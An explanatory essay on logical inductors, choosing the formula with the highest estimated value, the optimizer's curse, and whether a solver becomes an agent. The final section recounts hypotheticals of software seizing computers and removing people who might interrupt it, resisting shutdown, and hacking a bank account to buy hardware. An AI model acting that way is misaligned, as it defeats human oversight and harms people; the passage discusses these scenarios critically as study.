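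The fourth step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Each point of the cube is a list of prices, one for each sentence that the combined trader might trade. The map adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The map is continuous because the trader's strategy is.

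At prices that this map leaves unchanged, the trader buys a sentence only if its price is 1, because otherwise the map would raise the price. Likewise, the trader sells a sentence only if its price is 0. Buying at 1 or selling at 0 cannot make a profit in any world, so the trader gains nothing.

Because the exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, the algorithm tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ on day n in every world. The trader's total gain therefore never exceeds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Since its profits are bounded, it does not exploit the market, so no efficiently computable trader does either.

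### A small market with numbers

A market with only two traders shows how prices come to reflect a pattern. The sentence for day n is "the last digit of 3^(10^(n+1) + 2) is 9". All these sentences are true for the same reason that D is 1, and the sentence for day 49 uses the same power of 3 as D. For simplicity, we assume that the deductive process publishes each sentence before the next day's trading.

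The first trader uses only the fact that powers of 3 end in 3, 9, 7 or 1, and treats the four digits as equally likely. It starts with 8 units of money and, at a price of p, buys 0.25 − p shares for every unit it has. When p is above 0.25, this number is negative, so the trader sells. The second trader also uses the exponent's remainder after division by 4. It starts with 1 unit and buys 1 − p shares for every unit it has.

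On day 1, the two orders cancel when 8 × (0.25 − p) + 1 × (1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/3. At this price, the first trader sells 2/3 of a share and the second buys it. When the sentence turns out to be true, each share pays 1, so the second trader gains 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44, and the first loses the same amount. The next day, the second trader has more money to trade with, and the price at which the orders cancel rises to 0.37.

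| Day | Price of the day's sentence | Second trader's money before trading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 6.31 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 7.91 |
| 49 | 0.97 | 8.63 |

The second trader profits, but it can never win more than the 8 units the first trader started with, so it does not exploit the market. If the price had stayed at 1/3, the second trader's profits would have had no limit.

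In the full algorithm, a trader with this pattern would compete with a growing number of other traders, most of them useless, and might start with a very small weight. The algorithm also doesn't record what it has learned about powers of 3 in any single place. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* calls the way a logical inductor updates its prices "not very transparent".

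### From prices to values

The formulas on a selector's list define numbers, but the market prices only sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues connect the two with *logically uncertain variables*. A logically uncertain variable is a formula that has a value, and here the theory must also prove that the value lies between 0 and 1. Their example is "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, 0 otherwise". Every formula on a selector's list is a logically uncertain variable.

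Let Pₙ("…") be the price of a sentence on day n. The inductor's *expectation* of a variable X on that day, Eₙ(X), is

Eₙ(X) = the sum, over i = 0, 1, …, n − 1, of (1/n) · Pₙ("X is greater than i/n")

In ordinary probability theory, the mean of a random quantity between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve that plots the probability that the quantity exceeds x against x. The sum is modeled on this rule and approximates the area with n strips of width 1/n.

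The expectation formula always gives an estimate between 0 and 1, because it averages n prices that each lie in that range. Multiplying each possible value by its price and adding up the results could give an estimate above 1, because an inductor may not have learned yet that X has only one value. For example, if it priced both "B is 8/9" and "B is 1" at 0.9, those two terms alone would add up to 1.7.

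For formula B, a distant digit of π divided by 9, take n = 3 and suppose that the prices treat the ten digits as equally likely. B is greater than 0 if the digit is at least 1, greater than 1/3 if it is at least 4, and greater than 2/3 if it is at least 7. The three prices are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so

E₃(B) = (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.6

The mean of B is 0.5. The estimate is too high because the curve is decreasing and each strip is as tall as the curve at the strip's left edge. With coherent prices, the error is at most 1/n. For n = 9, the prices are 0.9, 0.8, …, 0.1, and the formula gives exactly 0.5.

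In the first few days, this rounding can determine which formula is chosen. On day 2, even with sensible prices, formula A has an expectation of 1, because 0.6 is greater than both 0 and 1/2. For C, the larger of two digits is at least 1 with probability 0.99 and at least 5 with probability 0.75, so its expectation is 0.87. A selector would return A only because the strips are so wide. By day 100, the rounding error is at most 0.01.

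### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion alone, so these properties hold for every logical inductor, not just the one the paper constructs. Each argument shows that if the prices lacked the property, some efficient trader could exploit them.

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept dropping below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 0.2 per round at limited risk. The expectation of every logically uncertain variable also converges.

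The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Theorems have a limiting price of 1 and refutable sentences have 0. If the theory proves that two sentences can't both be true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their separate limiting prices. If the price of a theorem settled at 0.9, a trader could wait for its proof and then buy one share a day, gaining about 0.1 on each.

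For an undecidable sentence, the limit of the price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader with 1 unit of money could buy one share when the price was below 1/2, another when it was below 1/4, and so on. The trader could buy arbitrarily many shares this way for at most 1 unit in total. Since no proof refutes the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which all the shares pay.

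Formula N is 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise. Its certified lower bound stayed at 0 forever, but a logical inductor's expectation of N converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. This convergence doesn't guarantee a better choice. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that the limiting price of the consistency statement need not be particularly high, so the expectation of N may well stay below A's 0.6.

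The inductor can become nearly certain about limited versions of the same question. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer" tends to 1, but the price of the statement that there is no such proof of any length tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

A logical inductor can learn to assign high probabilities to theorems before they are proved, a result that Garrabrant and colleagues call *provability induction*. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a sequence of theorems that some program can write down efficiently. Then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth theorem on day n, tends to 1, even if the proofs grow so fast that the deductive process falls further and further behind. Garrabrant and colleagues put more weight on this result than on coherence in the limit. Coherence in the limit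 would not be much of an advance on its own, since an algorithm that Demski published in 2012 already had it, and a program could get the right limits for theorems by waiting for their proofs.

For example, suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but arithmetic can't prove this in general. Running the program on any single input proves it for that input. The sentences "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" are easy to write down, so from some day on the market prices the nth sentence close to 1 on day n, perhaps long before anyone could finish the run. The paper compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy began trusting Ramanujan's new unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

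The trader behind this result buys a share when the day's sentence is priced below, say, 0.95, then waits until the deductive process has confirmed that sentence before buying again. It never has more than 1 unit at risk and gains at least 0.05 each time. If sentences kept appearing at such prices, its profits would be unbounded.

A version of this result for expectations covers certified lower bounds. If X₁, X₂, … is an efficiently computable sequence of variables and, for each one, the theory proves that its value is at least b, then Eₙ(Xₙ) is at least b, up to an error that tends to 0 as n grows. The estimates therefore come to satisfy lower bounds that a proof-search selector has not yet found.

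The inductor also learns how sentences constrain one another. If an efficiently computable sequence of equal-sized groups of sentences has exactly one true sentence in each group, the sum of the probabilities the inductor assigns to the nth group on day n approaches 1 as n grows. For example, before anyone has computed a particular digit of π, the inductor can assign probabilities that add up to about 1 to the ten sentences "this digit is a 0", "this digit is a 1" and so on.

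**Learning frequencies.** Often there is no pattern that an efficient method can use. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of decidable sentences *pseudorandom with frequency p* if p is the long-run share of true sentences in every infinite selection that an efficient method can make from it. The method may give sentences fractional weights and may use the market's own prices. For such a sequence, Pₙ(φₙ), the market's price for the nth sentence on day n, tends to p.

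The main example uses the Ackermann function, which grows very fast, to select digits of π that are extremely far out. If nothing in the market helps to predict these digits, the price on day n of "the nth of these digits is a 7" approaches 0.1 as n grows. The price of each such sentence later moves to 0 or 1, once there has been enough time to compute the digit.

**Linearity of expectation.** Suppose the theory proves that Zₙ = aₙXₙ + bₙYₙ, where the variables form efficiently computable sequences and the coefficients are bounded and efficiently computable. Then the difference between Eₙ(Zₙ) and aₙEₙ(Xₙ) + bₙEₙ(Yₙ) tends to 0. For example, in a series of lists with fresh versions of B and C, the expectation of the formula "the average of B and C" would come to be about (0.5 + 0.683)/2, or 0.59. Taking the larger of two values isn't linear, so C can have a mean of 0.683 even though each of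 its digits, divided by 9, has a mean of 0.5.

Further theorems, discussed in later sections, cover bias in the estimates, prices on statements about the inductor itself, and conditioning on new axioms.

### No dates, and no practical running time

All these results describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues say that an inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if, for every margin of error ε, there is a day N after which the nth price on day n is within ε of its target. But they give no upper bound on N and warn that convergence may take a very long time.

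The logical induction criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any single day. If we take a logical inductor and set every price on day 23 to 0, the result is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit from one bad day. So if a selector has to return a formula on day 23, the criterion doesn't guarantee that the estimates it uses are any good.

The algorithm is also slow. It tries one list of fractions after another as prices, checking each list against every combination of truth values for the sentences under consideration, until a list passes. For m sentences, there can be up to 2^m combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of how to manage logical uncertainty.

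They also point out that the algorithm does not select which statements to work on. This is a serious limitation for a selector, because a logical inductor cannot direct its computation towards the formulas on the list, let alone towards D.

Some of these limits apply to any algorithm. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no computable function can give every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 1 and also give "A or B" the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever A and B provably exclude each other. If there were such a function, a program could go through all the sentences of arithmetic in turn and accept each one or its negation, always keeping the probability that all the accepted sentences are true together above 0. The accepted sentences would form a consistent theory that settles every question of arithmetic, but Gödel's first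 incompleteness theorem shows that no program can produce one.

The best remaining option is a function that is computable in the limit, meaning that a program can print better and better guesses at each probability but can't calculate how close they are. A logical inductor's limiting prices are such a function. Mercier and colleagues think computability in the limit is no use to finite reasoners, for whom "a miss here is as good as a mile". They contrast it with large-sample statistical methods, which also work only in the limit but have known rates of convergence.

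Mercier and colleagues do not discuss logical inductors, and their objection applies only in part. A logical inductor's prices on any given day are computable, because it gives up exact coherence at every finite stage. Provability induction and the result on frequencies apply to these daily prices, not only to a limit that nobody can inspect. But neither result gives a rate of convergence, so that part of the objection still applies. Mercier and colleagues leave open how to define a computable probability function that learns logically, and the logical induction criterion looks like one candidate.

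### The four-formula example

A selector built on a logical inductor computes the expectation of every formula on its list and returns the one with the highest expectation. Once the inductor has run long enough that rounding no longer matters, the expectations for the four formulas might develop as follows.

| Formula | Before the pattern in powers of 3 affects prices | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
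| A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| D | 0.556 | 0.98 |

The selector first returns C and later switches to D. The proof-search selector would return A until it found a proof about D. The 0.98 figure comes from assuming that the market prices "the last digit is 9" at 0.97, as in the two-trader market, and divides the remaining 0.03 equally among the digits 3, 7 and 1.

These numbers are all illustrative. No theorem establishes when the selector switches from C to D, or that it returns C before then. Provability induction applies to the sequence of sentences about 3^(10^(n+1) + 2), but it only guarantees prices close to 1 from some unknown member of the sequence onwards. D's sentence is the 49th member. If prices are close to 1 only from the millionth member onwards, the theorem does not constrain the price of D's sentence on day 49. We know only that this price eventually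 tends to 1, because the sentence is a theorem, and waiting for the proof would be enough to achieve that.

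## How good is a choice made from such estimates?

The simplest selector based on a logical inductor returns the formula with the highest expectation on day n. The quality of its choice depends on how accurate the expectations are. Selection also matters, because the highest of many estimates tends to be an overestimate.

### The limit and the deadline

On a fixed finite list, the selector's shortfall tends to 0 if the theory determines the value of every formula, because each expectation then converges to the true value. Suppose that on some day every expectation is within ε of the true value. If the selector returns Xᵢ and the formula with the largest value is Xⱼ, then

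vᵢ ≥ Eₙ(Xᵢ) − ε ≥ Eₙ(Xⱼ) − ε ≥ vⱼ − 2ε

so the shortfall is at most 2ε. In the four-formula example, D is worth 1, and any formula worth less than 1 is worth at most 8/9. Once every expectation is off by less than 1/18, the selector returns a formula worth 1 on that day and every later day.

A selector that waited for proofs of the values would also meet this guarantee, so it doesn't favour a logical inductor over proof search. The guarantee can also fail without the proviso about the theory. The undecidable formula O, "1 if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, 0 otherwise", is worth 0, but its expectation converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. If that number is above 0.6, a selector choosing between O and A eventually always returns O, with a shortfall of 0.6, while a proof-search selector returns A.

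Convergence also guarantees nothing about the choice on any particular day. The criterion doesn't constrain prices on any finite set of days, so for any deadline, some logical inductor ranks the worst formula first every day up to that deadline. Useful guarantees would need to relate accuracy to computing time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, notes that the theory lacks an effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

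### The optimizer's curse

Even when each estimate is right on average, the estimate of the chosen option tends to be too high. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and analysed it for business decisions. In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2.

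The options on a selector's list usually differ in value, so some of the winner's lead over the average is real. Suppose a selector estimates 100 formulas whose true values have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05. Each estimate has an error with mean 0 and the same standard deviation, and all the values and errors are independent and normally distributed. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.071. The largest of 100 normal draws averages about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning estimate averages 0.5 + 2.51 × 0.071, or about 0.68. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from the errors, so on average only half of the winner's lead is real.

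| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Winner's estimate | 0.677 |
| Winner's true value | 0.589 |
| Largest true value on the list | 0.625 |
| True value of a formula picked at random | 0.500 |

The estimates are still well worth using, because the selector's average shortfall is 0.036, against 0.125 for a random pick. But they overstate the value of its choices, which is 0.677 by the estimates and 0.589 in fact. A selector that uses certified lower bounds never overestimates its choice, because a certified bound can't exceed the true value.

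The curse weakens as the gaps between the true values grow, because the options become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in a correction to some of their simulation results. If the true values had a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.05, with the same errors, the average disappointment would fall from 0.089 to 0.040.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the value and combine it with prior knowledge by Bayes' rule. When values and errors are normally distributed, this amounts to moving every estimate part of the way towards the mean:

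shrunk estimate = m + s²/(s² + e²) · (estimate − m)

Here m is the mean of the true values, s is their standard deviation, and e is the standard deviation of the errors. In the example, s and e are equal, so each estimate moves halfway to 0.5. The winner's average estimate falls from 0.677 to 0.589, which matches its average true value.

Both the original and the shrunk estimates are unbiased, but in different senses. Among formulas whose true value is 0.55, the original estimates average 0.55. Among formulas whose shrunk estimate is 0.55, the true values average 0.55. A selector sees the estimates and not the true values, so it needs the second kind of unbiasedness. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online discussion of the paper, includes a passage in which Smith and Winkler say for this reason that we should work with the distribution of the values given the estimates.

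In the example, shrinking doesn't change the choice because it moves every estimate by the same proportion, which keeps them in the same order. The order can change when some estimates are more accurate than others. If we add formula A, which is worth exactly 0.6, to the 100 uncertain formulas, a selector that uses the original estimates almost never returns A, because the best of the 100 estimates is nearly always above 0.6. The formulas it returns are worth about 0.589 on average. After shrinking, an uncertain formula beats A only if its original estimate was above 0.7. The selector therefore returns A on about four lists in five, and its average rises to about 0.602. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) likewise argues that shrinking can improve the choice as well as the forecast.

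The formula is hard to apply because it needs m, s and e. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.05 but the selector uses 0.1, it shrinks the winner's estimate only to 0.642, which is 0.053 too high. If it uses 0.025, it shrinks the estimate to 0.535, which is too low by the same amount. Mudd and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior. In simulations, their method performed well even when its assumptions about sampling and selection were wrong.

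A selector with a long list can learn some of these numbers from the list. The average of the 100 estimates is a good guess at m. If the selector knows the error variance e², it can subtract this from the variance of the estimates to get s². Statisticians call this kind of approach hierarchical because it treats the values as draws from an unknown distribution. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar 2007 paper, both the 2007 paper and Smith and Winkler's used hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

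Adjusting the estimates solves the problem if the prior is right, because the adjusted estimates are averages over everything compatible with what the selector has seen. One reader of the online discussion objected that the adjusted estimates face the same problem again. This objection holds when the prior is mistaken, because a selector that chooses the highest adjusted estimate will favour formulas whose values the prior overestimates.

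### Unbiasedness over a long series of choices

A logical inductor has no explicit prior over the values on a list, but it can learn from earlier lists that its highest estimates were too high. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about the kind of unbiasedness a selector needs, because the theorems hold when we pick out cases by looking at the prices.

The first guarantee for a logical inductor's prices is calibration. If an efficiently computable sequence assigns each day a sentence that the theory can prove or refute, then among the sentences priced at about 0.8 on their assigned day, the share that are true converges to about 0.8, if it converges at all. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner can improve her calibration by cheating. If too few of her "80%" predictions come true, she can also assign 80% to some statements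 she is sure of.

A stronger requirement is that no efficient method of picking cases should reveal a bias. Let Y₁, Y₂, … be an efficiently computable sequence of formulas, one for each day, with values y₁, y₂, … that the theory determines. Give each day a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, so that the weights add up to infinity. The weights may depend on the market's prices, provided that they vary continuously with them. The weighted bias up to day n is

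[w₁(E₁(Y₁) − y₁) + … + wₙ(Eₙ(Yₙ) − yₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

By the theorem on *recurring unbiasedness*, this number comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again. If it converges, it converges to 0.

A reasoner's average bias may never converge, even if every estimate is sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are all true if a certain very distant digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give every sentence a probability of 0.5. But each block contains about 90% of all the sentences up to its end. At the end of a true block, at least about 90% of the sentences so far have been true, so her estimates have been too low by at least about 0.4 on average. At the end of a false block, they have been too high by at least about 0.4. Her average bias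 repeatedly passes through 0 but never settles there.

The bias does converge to 0 if the inductor gets feedback in time. This means that the weights count only certain days, and that the value for each counted day can be computed before the next counted day arrives, in time proportional to that next day's number. If computing the value for day n takes n² steps, the days 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 satisfy the condition, because each is the square of the one before. The guarantee covers fewer days when the formulas are harder to evaluate. If the computation takes 2ⁿ steps, for example, the counted days could be 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536.

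Feedback matters because a trader can profit from a bias only if it limits its losses. If it learns the result of each bet before placing the next, it never needs to have much money at risk. A trader that has to place thousands of bets before learning any results could lose them all at once.

These theorems also hold for combinations of formulas, such as "0.3 times X₁ plus 0.7 times X₂". The coefficients may change every day and may depend continuously on the prices, as long as the sum of their absolute values stays below a fixed bound. The theorems therefore come close to covering a selector's choice, which can be written as a combination in which the chosen formula has coefficient 1 and all the others have coefficient 0.

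### A maximum without jumps

The rule "return the formula with the highest expectation" is not continuous. Suppose A has an expectation of 0.6. When the expectation of C rises from 0.5999 to 0.6001, the coefficient of C jumps from 0 to 1. Traders can't use such a rule, because suitable prices are guaranteed to exist only if the traders' strategies are continuous. The unbiasedness theorems therefore don't apply to it.

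A smoothed version avoids the jump. Let eᵢ be the expectation of Xᵢ, let M be the highest expectation on the list, and choose a small margin δ, such as 0.01. Each formula gets a score

sᵢ = max(0, eᵢ − M + δ)/δ

and its share is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The highest formula always has a score of 1, so the sum is at least 1 and the division is safe. A formula that is δ or more below the top gets no share at all. The calculation uses only operations that Garrabrant and colleagues allow in a trading strategy: addition, multiplication, maxima, fixed fractions, and division by a number that is at least 1.

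If A has an expectation of 0.6 and no other formula comes close, C's share changes as follows when δ is 0.01.

| Expectation of C | Share of C, strict rule | Share of C, smoothed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.590 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.595 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.600 | 0 (tie goes to A) | 1/2 |
| 0.605 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.610 | 1 | 1 |

A selector has to return a single formula, but it can treat the shares as probabilities and draw a formula at random. Over many independent draws, the average value of the chosen formulas will be close to the average value of the blend, which is the combination of formulas with the shares as coefficients.

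The unbiasedness theorems apply to this blend, so on days with feedback its average expectation and average true value become equal in the long run. The blend's expectation is never more than δ below the highest on the list, so the highest expectations end up at most δ too high on average. If the inductor were given a long series of lists like the one with 100 formulas and kept expecting 0.677 from formulas worth 0.589, a trader could sell the blend every day and gain nearly 0.09 each time. The inductor must therefore learn to shrink its highest estimates, even though it isn't given m, s or e.

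Unbiased estimates alone don't ensure good choices, since an estimator that gave all 100 formulas an estimate of 0.5 would also be unbiased about its winners. But the theorem for combinations limits how much better another method can do. Let Z be the formula that some efficient method picks from the day's list. The expectation of Z can't be higher than M, so the combination "Z minus the blend" has an expectation of at most δ. The inductor is unbiased about this combination too, so in the long run the other method's average value on days with feedback is at most δ higher than the blend's. The margin can shrink over time, for example to 1/n on day n, because the rule only has to be continuous on each day. With a shrinking margin, no efficient method of choosing does better on average in the limit. This is the comparison with similarly limited methods that seemed fairer than requiring the average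 shortfall to vanish.

Without feedback, the guarantee is weaker. The other method may be far ahead at times, but it can't stay ahead by more than a fixed amount forever. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a result for values that look random to the inductor. The values need to look random only in selections that are spread out over time, so that earlier cases can be decided before later ones count. This result covers the sentences in blocks, which the inductor does learn to price at about 0.5. It also covers the endless series of lists containing A and fresh versions of B and C. If the digits of π look random in this sense, the expectation of each day's C approaches 0.683, the selector returns C every time from some day on, and its average shortfall tends to the minimum of 0.126.

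The difference between the strict and the smoothed rule can matter. Suppose a strict selector receives the self-referential list from the first section every day. The list contains H, worth 1/2, and S, worth 1 if the selector returns H that day and 0 otherwise.

If the expectation of S were clearly above 1/2 on infinitely many days, the selector would return S on those days, S would be worth 0, and traders could profit by selling it. If the expectation were clearly below 1/2 on infinitely many days, S would be worth 1 on those days and traders could profit by buying it. The expectation of S therefore approaches 1/2. By recurring unbiasedness, the proportion of days on which S is worth 1 is close to 1/2 infinitely often. At those points, the strict selector has returned S on about half of all days, each time with an estimated value of about 1/2 and an actual value of 0. The inductor's estimates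 of S are therefore unbiased, but its estimates of the formulas the selector returns are biased, however long the inductor runs.

### When only the chosen formula's value is revealed

The deductive process publishes proofs about every formula on a list, whichever one the selector returns. In other settings, the only feedback is the value of the chosen formula, just as someone trying out restaurants or medicines usually learns only about the ones they try. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of boundedly rational inductive agents, introduced earlier, addresses this kind of feedback.

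Many researchers judge a learner on such problems by its regret, the shortfall added up over all rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard because it can favour lower rewards when the options depend on the learner. In one of their examples, p is the probability that the learner takes option 1. The reward for option 1 is 1/4 + p/2, and the reward for option 2 is always p/4 higher. A learner that always takes option 1 gets 3/4, but its regret per round is 1/4 because option 2 would have given 1. A learner that always takes option 2 has no regret but gets only 1/4.

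In their own theory, the learner picks an option in each round and estimates its reward. A *hypothesis* is a program that, in each round, recommends an option and promises a specific reward. The learner rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the learner estimated. To test a hypothesis, the learner must take the option it recommends. The hypothesis's *record* is the total reward received across all its tests minus the total it promised in them.

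The theory has two requirements:

- **No overestimation.** The learner's average estimate must not exceed its average reward in the limit.
- **Coverage.** For every hypothesis under consideration, either the learner rejects it in only finitely many rounds, or the hypothesis's record in the rounds where the learner rejects it falls without limit.

Each requirement is easy to meet alone. A learner that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 covers every hypothesis, because no promise can exceed 1. Together, the requirements force the learner to find good options. It can't ignore a high promise without evidence that the promise is false, and it can't give high estimates that its rewards fail to match.

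Suppose that in each round the learner chooses between A and a fresh version of C, then finds out the value of its choice. One hypothesis always recommends A and promises 0.6. A's value is exactly 0.6, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the learner can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the learner's estimate is at least 0.6. Another hypothesis always recommends C and promises 0.68. If the digits of π look random to the learner, C's value averages about 0.683 in the tests, so this hypothesis's record grows and the learner must eventually stop rejecting it too. The learner's estimates are then at least 0.68, and by the first requirement its average reward must also reach at least 0.68, which is more than A provides. Repeating the argument with promises ever closer to C's mean shows that the learner returns C in almost every round.

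Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a learner exists by constructing one that holds an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts empty.

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward that it promises, or everything in its account if that is less.
2. The learner takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and uses the bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
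4. Every hypothesis in play receives a small allowance. In round n, the ith hypothesis might get 1/(n · i²).

The highest bidder in an auction is often the one that overestimates the prize most, which is another form of the optimizer's curse. Here the winner loses the amount by which it overestimated. A hypothesis that bids 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4, and after a few such losses it no longer has enough money to bid 0.9. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so it still gets another chance from time to time. However, the total allowance paid out per round tends to 0, and the learner's total overestimation can't exceed the sum of all the allowances. With the allowance above, that sum is about 24 after a million rounds, or 0.000024 per round.

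If each hypothesis runs within some time limit, the learner can run the auction in that limit multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as we like. It can't stay within the same limit, because some hypothesis could then calculate the learner's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The learner would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it, which violates coverage.

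This theory doesn't require probabilities for all sentences. The learner produces one estimate per round, for the option it takes, whereas a logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of its language. The learner's estimates therefore need not fit together as an inductor's do. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger requirement could make them do so. They conjecture that a logical inductor combined with random or random-looking choices could be used to build a learner of their kind, but they don't want rationality to depend on randomising.

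The theory also has no practical timetable. The tenth hypothesis would need more than 10^43 rounds to save 1 unit from the allowance given above, although it could earn money sooner by winning auctions with low bids.

### Directing an inductor at one sentence

A selector with a deadline should ideally spend its time on the formulas that could change its choice. In the online discussion of the optimizer's curse, one commenter suggests examining the options with the highest estimates most closely, to try to show that they are worse than they look, and then penalising any remaining uncertainty in the final choice. Further checks help because the original selection does not bias them. A second, independent estimate of the winner among the 100 formulas, with the same typical error, averages 0.589 rather than 0.677.

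The logical inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct spreads its computation over all sentences, but some informal proposals would direct it at a single one. One proposal is to run the traders first on the chosen sentence, then on other sentences with probability proportional to how strongly their prices affect its price. For D, the chosen sentence might be "the last digit of 3^(10^50 + 2) is 9". If traders had found that its price moves with the price of "10^50 + 2 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4", the inductor would spend more time on that sentence and less on the digits of π. It would be difficult to prove that this settles the chosen sentence sooner, and nobody knows whether it would work in practice.

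## When does a program that chooses formulas become an agent?

The selectors described so far only return a formula. They still optimise, because they look for the largest value they can find. Arguments about powerful optimisers often rely on the assumption that such a program will eventually try to change its surroundings. Whether this assumption is reasonable for a selector depends on what "optimiser" means.

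### Two senses of "optimizer"

*Two senses of “optimizer”* (Skalse, 2019) separates two meanings of the word. A SAT solver is an optimizer in the first sense because it solves a computational problem, and a human being is one in the second sense because people take actions that reliably push their environment in some direction. We can call the first kind of system a *solver* and the second an *agent*.

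A solver need not be an agent. Skalse imagines connecting a linear program solver, which maximises a weighted sum under constraints, to the controls of a simulated environment. Unless the connection is unusually clever, the solver's outputs will not move the environment in any particular direction. There can also be agents that are not solvers, such as a simple learning program that keeps a table of scores for each action in each situation and adjusts the scores after every reward. The program learns to steer its environment reliably, but Skalse holds that it runs no optimisation algorithm internally.

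A selector is a solver. Skalse criticizes arguments that move from solvers to agents without explaining the step, and his main example is a passage from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom describes software that plans its own search for a solution and finds a plan that begins with getting more computers and removing people who might interrupt it. Skalse accepts that such software could be a very strong solver, but he has seen no good argument that it would therefore choose its outputs for their effects on the world.

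In the discussion of Skalse's post, Rohin Shah proposed that the difference is knowledge of the environment. If we wrote the workings of the world into a SAT problem and asked a very powerful solver for actions that achieve some goal, the solver would look like an agent. But when another commenter asked about a solver that finds such plans and does not carry them out, Shah said that this felt more like a mere solver. The difficulty is clearer with a brute-force search, which, given enough computing power, could solve any SAT problem, including one that describes our world, by trying every assignment. It would be as competent as any solver can be, but it would only print an answer. Knowledge also doesn't seem necessary for agency, since the program with the table of scores has no model of its environment.

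Another commenter objected that every solver is already an agent, because every program runs on a physical computer that affects its surroundings. On this view, an algorithm is only our description of what some matter is doing, and what we call a solver is an agent behind guardrails that may fail. Skalse replies by comparing a computer that solves large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. Both are physical, and the first may even be the better solver, but only the second is steering anything outside its calculation. The first may still change its environment by warming the room, but it isn't aiming at any temperature.

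The objection does identify a flaw in some designs. One commenter describes a program that searches for the program that will deliver an answer soonest. It might select one that uses the computer's circuits to send radio signals, breaks into a bank account through a nearby router and buys faster hardware. The commenter proposes scoring programs by a fixed estimate of their running time instead of their actual running time. Hutter's algorithm already does this by comparing proved bounds on the number of steps, which faster hardware does not reduce.

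Where steering begins is still an open question. *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a short forum exchange, offers only a rough test, which is whether the system reaches the same target from many starting points and despite many obstacles. One commenter on Skalse's post prefers to look at the mechanism and defines an agent as an optimizer that searches over its own possible actions. By that definition, a proof-search program is very close to being an agent.

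### Making decisions by proof search

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, describes a program, agent(), inside a larger program, world(). When world() runs, it calls agent(), which returns a number standing for an action, and then world() returns a payoff. Both programs are deterministic, and agent() has the full source code of both.

1. Go through all proofs up to some fixed length.
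2. Record every theorem of the form "if agent() returns a, then world() returns u".
3. Return the a that goes with the largest recorded u.

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts 1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it predicts that the player will also take a second box containing 1,000. In the program, world() calls agent() twice, first for the prediction and then for the actual choice. agent() returns 1 to take only the closed box and 2 to take both.

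| agent() returns | In the closed box | From the second box | world() returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both rows follow from the text of world() alone, so the proofs are short. The program finds them, returns 1 and receives 1,000,000.

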